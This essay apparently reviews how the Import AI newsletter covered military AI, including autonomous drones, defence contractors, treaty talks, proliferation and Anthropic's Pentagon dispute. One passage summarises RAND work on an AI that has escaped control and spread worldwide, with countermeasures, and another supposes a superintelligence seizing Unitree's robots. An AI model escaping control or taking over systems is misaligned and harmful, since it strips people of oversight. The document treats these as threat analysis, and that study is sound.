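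In *Import AI 282* (2022), Clark reported that US Special Operations Command had given Anduril, a young American weapons company, a contract worth about a billion dollars for defences against drones. He warned that the company had probably received far less, because the contract was of the "indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity" type, in which the government agrees to terms and a maximum, then orders as much or as little as it wants within that limit. The system was built around Lattice, software that automatically detects, classifies and tracks targets and offers its users options for responding. Clark thought it notable that a newcomer had got through Washington's procurement process, and said it would take a couple of years to see whether Anduril could win more defence customers. It did so in April 2024, when the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build its first Collaborative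 Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters.

By December 2022 Clark had become a supporter of Anduril. Clark (2022), in *Import AI 311*, reported that the company had raised $1.48 billion. Anduril made drones, sensors and command systems that worked together, including a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it has a target, then attacks by blowing itself up. Clark explained the company's appeal through the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making in which a commander observes, orients, decides and acts. The side that completes the loop faster can act before its enemy has finished reacting, and Clark's thesis was that "war is about speed, and AI increases speed". He hoped Anduril would keep breaking the hold of large contractors such as Lockheed Martin.

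It is a plausible account of what Anduril was trying to do, but the funding only shows that investors believed in it. Clark had no test showing that a commander with Anduril's products decides faster, let alone better. Faster observation doesn't help much if the slow step is a human checking whether the software has identified the target correctly, and removing that check would allow the high-regret mistakes the British researchers described.

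Palantir supplies data software to armies and intelligence agencies. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 330*, covered its plan to connect large language models to its customers' databases. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, suggested that an officer might ask which special forces units were closest to enemy tanks and had enough anti-tank missiles to attack. Clark said this was not science fiction, and he was right that the necessary components existed, since a language model can turn such a question into a search of the records. But the answer depends on the accuracy of those records, and a unit that fired its last missiles an hour ago may still be listed as well supplied.

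Clark drew a much broader conclusion from this announcement. During a debate over whether to pause AI development, he argued that states are unlikely to slow down when their survival is at stake, as it is in war. His argument is about incentives, and a company's letter adds little to it because it shows only that one supplier agreed. British procurement also suggests a qualification, since a state can badly want military AI and still be slow to get it.

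Palantir's military business has grown. *The Defence AI Digest*, published by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the Pentagon raised the ceiling on its contract for the company's Maven Smart System, which commanders use to direct operations, by $795 million to $1.3 billion through 2029. The stated reason was growing demand from military users, which is better evidence of growth than the higher ceiling. *The First AI-Driven War?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, as saying in March 2026 that people would look back on the war in Iran as the first large combat operation really driven by AI. He was describing his own company's product during the war, and an independent account of how officers used the software would be needed to establish how much it changed.

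### Jamming and autonomy in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gave Clark a reason, independent of sellers' claims, to expect autonomy in drones. A remotely flown attack drone needs a two-way radio link to carry the pilot's commands out and the camera's picture back. A jammer drowns these signals in noise. If the picture freezes when the drone is a few hundred metres from a tank, the pilot can no longer steer, and the drone will probably miss unless it can finish the flight on its own.

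Jamming can also block satellite navigation. An aircraft then has to estimate its position from its own measured movements, and Search puts the error at 0.8 nautical miles an hour or worse. Cheap drones carry cheaper instruments, so software that recognises the ground below is even more useful to them.

In issue 403, from March 2025, Clark argued that as jamming improved, "all the incentives point to increasing the autonomy of drones". This was a forecast, since human pilots still did most of the flying. But two months earlier, in issue 397, Clark had noticed bits of AI starting to appear in the war's air and sea drones, such as software that draws boxes around tanks or ships.

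Those boxes are more useful against jamming than they may sound. If the pilot marks a tank while the link still works, a program that can keep the tank in the middle of the picture can steer the drone through the last few seconds without radio. A person picked the target, so this does not make the drone an autonomous weapon. The pressure to let software choose a target arises only when jamming cuts the link before the pilot has found one. Clark's argument is therefore strong for automating the final approach but weaker for automating the choice of target, which is the step that worries people most.

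"All the incentives" is also too strong. Both armies have adopted drones that trail kilometres of thin optical fibre, which carries commands and video without radio. The fibre adds weight and can snag, but jamming doesn't affect it, so the pilot stays in control until impact without any AI. Commanders also have a good reason to want a pilot, because near a front line, where both sides may drive similar vehicles, a drone that picks its own targets could pick a friendly one.

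Events have so far moved slowly in the direction Clark expected. In June 2025, three months after issue 403, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that tracks the war, found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale. By April 2026, CSIS judged that Russia had likely fielded a fully autonomous system, though footage seldom shows conclusively whether a system is fully autonomous. Even if CSIS is right, one such system is far less than the autonomous fleets that Clark's argument implies, and he gave no date by which to expect them.

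## Autonomous weapons, company conduct and wider AI risk

Weapons that pick their own targets depend on researchers to develop the software, companies to supply it and governments to allow it. Clark has asked at different times what each group owes the public. In 2018 he wrote mostly about researchers who ignored the obvious uses of their work. By 2025 he was writing about wars over AI and against it, and his own company was supplying the Pentagon.

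### Researchers who warn and researchers who leave

When Clark covered the violence-spotting drone in issue 98, he wanted its developers to discuss misuse in the paper itself, "rather than afterwards following public criticism". Seven weeks later, in issue 105, he interviewed Brent Hecht, who chaired the Future of Computing Academy, part of a professional body for computer scientists. The academy had proposed that researchers list the downsides of their work as well as the upsides. One of Clark's examples was navigation software for disaster response, which others could repurpose for weapons.

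He applied this standard unevenly. In issue 109 Clark covered software from Queen Mary University of London and the startup Vision Semantics that finds a pedestrian on one camera and then identifies the same person elsewhere in the city. He called such systems essential to a digital surveillance state and regretted that the paper did not acknowledge this. In the next issue he covered a drone, built by Carnegie Mellon University and Yamaha, that keeps a moving person in the frame. He remarked that such drones might film and analyse a crowd, but did not criticise the researchers for leaving this out.

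A warning also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. By issue 211, in August 2020, one leading AI conference, NeurIPS, was asking authors to describe the "broader impacts" of their work, and another, ICLR, had written a code of ethics that told them to avoid harm. Clark asked how anyone would enforce the code and noted that ICLR apparently did not intend to. An author can write an honest paragraph about surveillance and still release the software the same day. Thinking about misuse probably does the most good at the start of a project, when a researcher can still withhold the data or choose a different problem, so a rule about the finished paper helps only if authors expect it by then.

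Joseph Redmon, who created the fast object-detection program YOLO, gave up computer vision research because he was worried about its military uses and its effect on privacy. Clark told his story in Import AI 211 because Baidu, the Chinese internet company, had just released a detector based on Redmon's third version of YOLO. It ran faster than a successor that a Russian developer had already produced. Clark called the two programs a "small crumb of evidence" for a forecast he had made in an essay for CSET, that researchers tied to authoritarian states would originate a growing share of powerful surveillance technology over the next five years. But two programs are weak evidence about the output of whole countries, and the Russian one came from an individual developer.

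Redmon's departure does not seem to have slowed YOLO. He had already published the version that Baidu built on and could not take it back. The Berkeley researchers who tested the Zhousidun warship pictures in 2024 used YOLOv8. His refusal may even have done harm, because if people with scruples leave a field, it is left to people with fewer. One can reply that he was deciding what he was willing to do himself, which can be right even if it doesn't change the outcome. But refusing can change the outcome only if the person has a rare skill or many others refuse too.

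### Google's pledge and the multinational problem

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract, and that June it published a set of AI principles. In issue 98 Clark referred to Maven as "a drone surveillance project" without naming it. He listed the four kinds of application that Google promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and found the list notable because public companies rarely restrict themselves so abruptly.

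The promise covered only weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. Software that sorts drone video for an analyst arguably has a different principal purpose, even if the analyst passes the results to someone planning a strike. Google also said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. Still, the principles had some effect. When Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, the Pentagon's cloud contract, that October, it gave two reasons, the principles and its lack of some required security certifications.

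In issue 101, a few weeks after the principles came out, Clark offered a general explanation for such conflicts. The American government had chosen to rely on private companies for its military technology, while other governments tended to invest directly in capabilities they considered vital. But the companies with the best AI had become multinationals with customers and staff all over the world, so they were reluctant to work for any one government, and their employees were protesting. He expected the American government's response to determine much of the country's AI policy.

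This explains some of Google's reluctance but fits the other cases poorly. Amazon and Microsoft were just as multinational, and both competed for JEDI. Clark's item was about Kairos, a facial recognition startup rather than a large multinational. Its chief executive refused on moral grounds to sell to police or government surveillance programmes, saying that such use "opens the door for gross misconduct".

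Google's later conduct also counts against the theory. In February 2025 the company removed its whole list of applications it would not pursue, including the promise about weapons. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, attributed the revised principles to global competition in AI. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together, including on national security. Google was at least as multinational in 2025 as in 2018, and its customers and staff were still international. Something else must have caused the change, most likely rivalry with China, a friendlier view of defence work in Silicon Valley and the size of the market.

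The protest therefore restricted one company for less than seven years. Other contractors continued the work on Maven, and Palantir now supplies its main software.

### The treaty talks, 2018 to 2026

Restraint was meant to come from joint pledges as well as promises by individual companies. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with risks from technology, published a pledge whose signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). The total on the pledge's page has since reached 5,218 (Future of Life Institute, 2018, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge*). The signatories, including Hassabis, agreed that people should never delegate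 the decision to take a human life to a machine. His 2025 post did not strictly contradict that, because a company can sell AI to an army without building a weapon that selects its own targets, but it shows how much military work the pledge left open.

States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed agreement that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Clark covered the talks in issue 110, in late August 2018, by briefly summarising an interview in The Verge with Amandeep Gill, the Indian diplomat who chaired the meetings. Gill thought AI might differ from earlier technologies mainly in the speed and scale of change, and in how hard it was to tell where people would deploy it. Clark joked that getting 125 member states to give their opinions and agree might be harder than dealing with an autonomous weapon.

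That November the states agreed to keep talking. In *Handful of Countries* (2018), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained that the new round had no clear objective and even less time for decisions. The handful of governments it blamed included those of the United States and Russia, and its account of the problem has turned out to be better than Clark's.

By September 2026 most members wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported that 76 states favoured negotiations, 70 of them voting members of the convention. But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. At the review conference in November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations. No great power led the group. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*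 (2026) reported that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Nobody committed to binding rules, although the UN secretary-general had wanted negotiations to be under way by the end of the year.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night of the meeting. Supporters of a treaty had started with a legally binding "protocol", then accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would negotiate an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The meeting was closed, so his account of who objected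 to what is partly second-hand, but the outcome he describes agrees with the news reports.

Supporters could now write a treaty elsewhere, without giving Russia or the United States a veto, as governments did for landmines in 1997. But neither Russia nor the United States joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might still discourage companies and smaller armies, but it would have the least effect on the states with the most advanced programmes.

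### Races, sharing and proliferation

In May 2023, while writing about Palantir, Clark argued that states were unlikely to slow AI down when their survival was at stake. Two months later he briefed the UN Security Council at its first meeting on AI. He said that governments should not leave the development of powerful AI to companies alone, and urged them to develop the ability to test systems for dangerous capabilities and misuse. These positions are in tension, because a government that tests whether a model would help make a weapon also learns something about making one, and several of the council's permanent members are among the countries competing hardest to develop AI.

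One way to persuade states to accept limits is to offer them benefits in return. Clark (2024), in *Import AI 381*, discussed "Chips for Peace", a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, who Clark noted was a former colleague. Member states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. O'Keefe acknowledged that the scheme would need a large budget and would be much weaker without China. Clark liked the direction but doubted that it would win enough support. He argued that a government that believes AI can decide the fate of nations will not be content to import a "safe" version while somebody else controls the means of making it.

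The best reply to Clark is that the desire for sovereignty does not always win, as nuclear history shows. The United States pursued O'Keefe's model, Atoms for Peace, from 1953, exporting reactors and helping to found the International Atomic Energy Agency, although Clark described it as a framework that the world "almost pursued". Most countries later promised to do without nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian technology, even though these weapons can decide the fate of nations. But this history also supports Clark, because India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

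AI may be harder to police than plutonium because developers may be able to train a large model on computers that are far apart. In a separate item in issue 381, Clark covered OpenDiLoCo, free software for this kind of training. Its developers used machines in Canada, Finland and two American states, and kept them busy 90 to 95% of the time. Clark pointed out that a customer could rent several small batches of computing power from different suppliers and so avoid rules meant to catch one large purchase. The test model had only 1.1 billion parameters, too few to concern regulators, but the method would make O'Keefe's third commitment harder to keep if it worked at a much larger scale.

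Clark's strongest statement on proliferation came in issue 397, in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Clark thought the most important detail was that DeepSeek then trained smaller, freely available models on 800,000 samples, including R1's written reasoning. Those models became much better at reasoning without going through the expensive process that had produced R1. He concluded that, to control such a skill, a government would have to restrict access to a model's outputs as well as to chips and electricity. Since anyone could now download R1 and generate more samples, he considered those forms of control "moot".

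Clark was right that nobody could recall R1, but "moot" is too strong a word for controls on chips. Copying spreads an existing ability, but developing the next one still takes a lot of computing power, as does running a capable model for millions of users. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that month that DeepSeek's progress made export controls more important. A reasoning model is also not a weapon. The same issue includes the item on software for sea drones, but Clark discussed the two separately, and they concern very different programs.

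### War over AI and war against it

If leaders expect AI to decide the balance of power, one of them might attack a rival's project before it succeeds. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, covered a study of this danger by RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. The study concerned projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. RAND's researchers thought the odds of an attack depended on the shift in power leaders expected, how well methods of attack would work, what they would cost, and whether conflict with the rival seemed inevitable anyway. An attack would be most likely if leaders believed AGI would bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially a lasting one for whoever built it first.

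Clark thought this created a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how powerful AI may become could make war more likely, but keeping quiet would leave leaders ignorant of something very important. He concluded that the future of conflict over AI probably depended on whether leaders were "AGI-pilled", or convinced of its power. That puts nearly all the weight on one of the four factors, but a convinced leader might still hold back if the rival had too many data centres to destroy or was certain to retaliate. Clark also thought the country in the lead was the likely attacker, but the country behind would feel at least as strongly the fear RAND described, of ending up at a hostile rival's mercy.

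RAND proposed making an attack harder by spreading AI development over many protected data centres. Another RAND essay, Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and assurances between rivals as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A leader who believed in AGI would then have a better option than bombing. But rivals would have to trust or check each other's promises, which the Geneva talks suggest would be hard.

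Seven weeks later Clark (2025), in *Import AI 436*, covered a RAND paper on how to fight an AI that had already escaped control and spread around the world. The researchers considered setting off nuclear warheads in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would wreck computers and power grids below. Covering the mainland United States with a strong enough pulse would take 50 to 100 warheads, and the damage to hospitals and food supplies would kill huge numbers of people. The researchers also considered shutting down the internet, but judged that physically disconnecting all of it in time would be impossible, and that an AI might cope with a damaged network better than people could. A third option was to release other programs to hunt down the AI or compete with it for computing power. Clark noted that the programs hunting the AI might have to be about as intelligent as it was, in which case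 humanity would first need a superintelligence it could trust.

He concluded that "we should never get into this fight", and it is hard to disagree. His other conclusion, that humanity could currently expect to lose, is less secure because the paper was about an AI that had already spread worldwide. An AI still inside a single company's data centre would be much easier to stop, which is a good argument for trying to detect trouble early. Neither issue mentions that the two RAND papers have conflicting implications. Dispersed and hardened data centres would deter a foreign attack, but they would also be harder to shut down if the AI inside them were the enemy.

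Clark sometimes warned of this kind of danger based on much more ordinary evidence. In issue 430 he reported that security researchers had found a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree sending data to outside servers without its owner's explicit consent, including a status report every five minutes. He acknowledged the "severe security threats", then argued that a superintelligence could take over all of Unitree's robots at once. The findings directly support the worry about spying, but a takeover would require an AI that does not exist yet.

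### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Clark's company, Anthropic, had military customers for most of this later period. In November 2024 it agreed with Palantir and Amazon to offer its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and gave similar ones to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's terms ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

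In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei refused in February. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. It said it had kept similar limits while accepting lawful use as the general standard. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case, so Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts.

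The Pentagon said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic feared. It objected to the principle that a private company could decide how the armed forces used a tool they had bought, perhaps in the middle of an operation. Unlike Amodei, elected governments answer to voters and courts. Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. An agency can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but he considered present models too unreliable to run them.

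That is a much weaker restriction than the 2018 pledge, whose signatories thought a machine should never decide to kill. A better model would remove Amodei's objection to the weapons but not the signatories'. The restriction also leaves both sides to settle how often the software picks the wrong target and who judges whether that is good enough. The supplier probably knows more about the model's failures, while the military knows more about the mission. Anthropic doesn't fit Clark's theory of reluctant multinationals, because it was an American company that had sought defence work and broke with the Pentagon over two specific uses.

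Clark's readers can easily learn where he works. The newsletter's Substack page identifies him as a co-founder of Anthropic, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, mentioned that he was taking paternity leave from the company. He discloses his connections less consistently within individual items. In issue 108 he attached a "bias alert" to a joke about a computer scientist he had met a couple of times, and in issue 381 he disclosed his friendship with O'Keefe. But in issue 430 he discussed attacks on AGI projects without mentioning that he had co-founded a company that might be running such a project.
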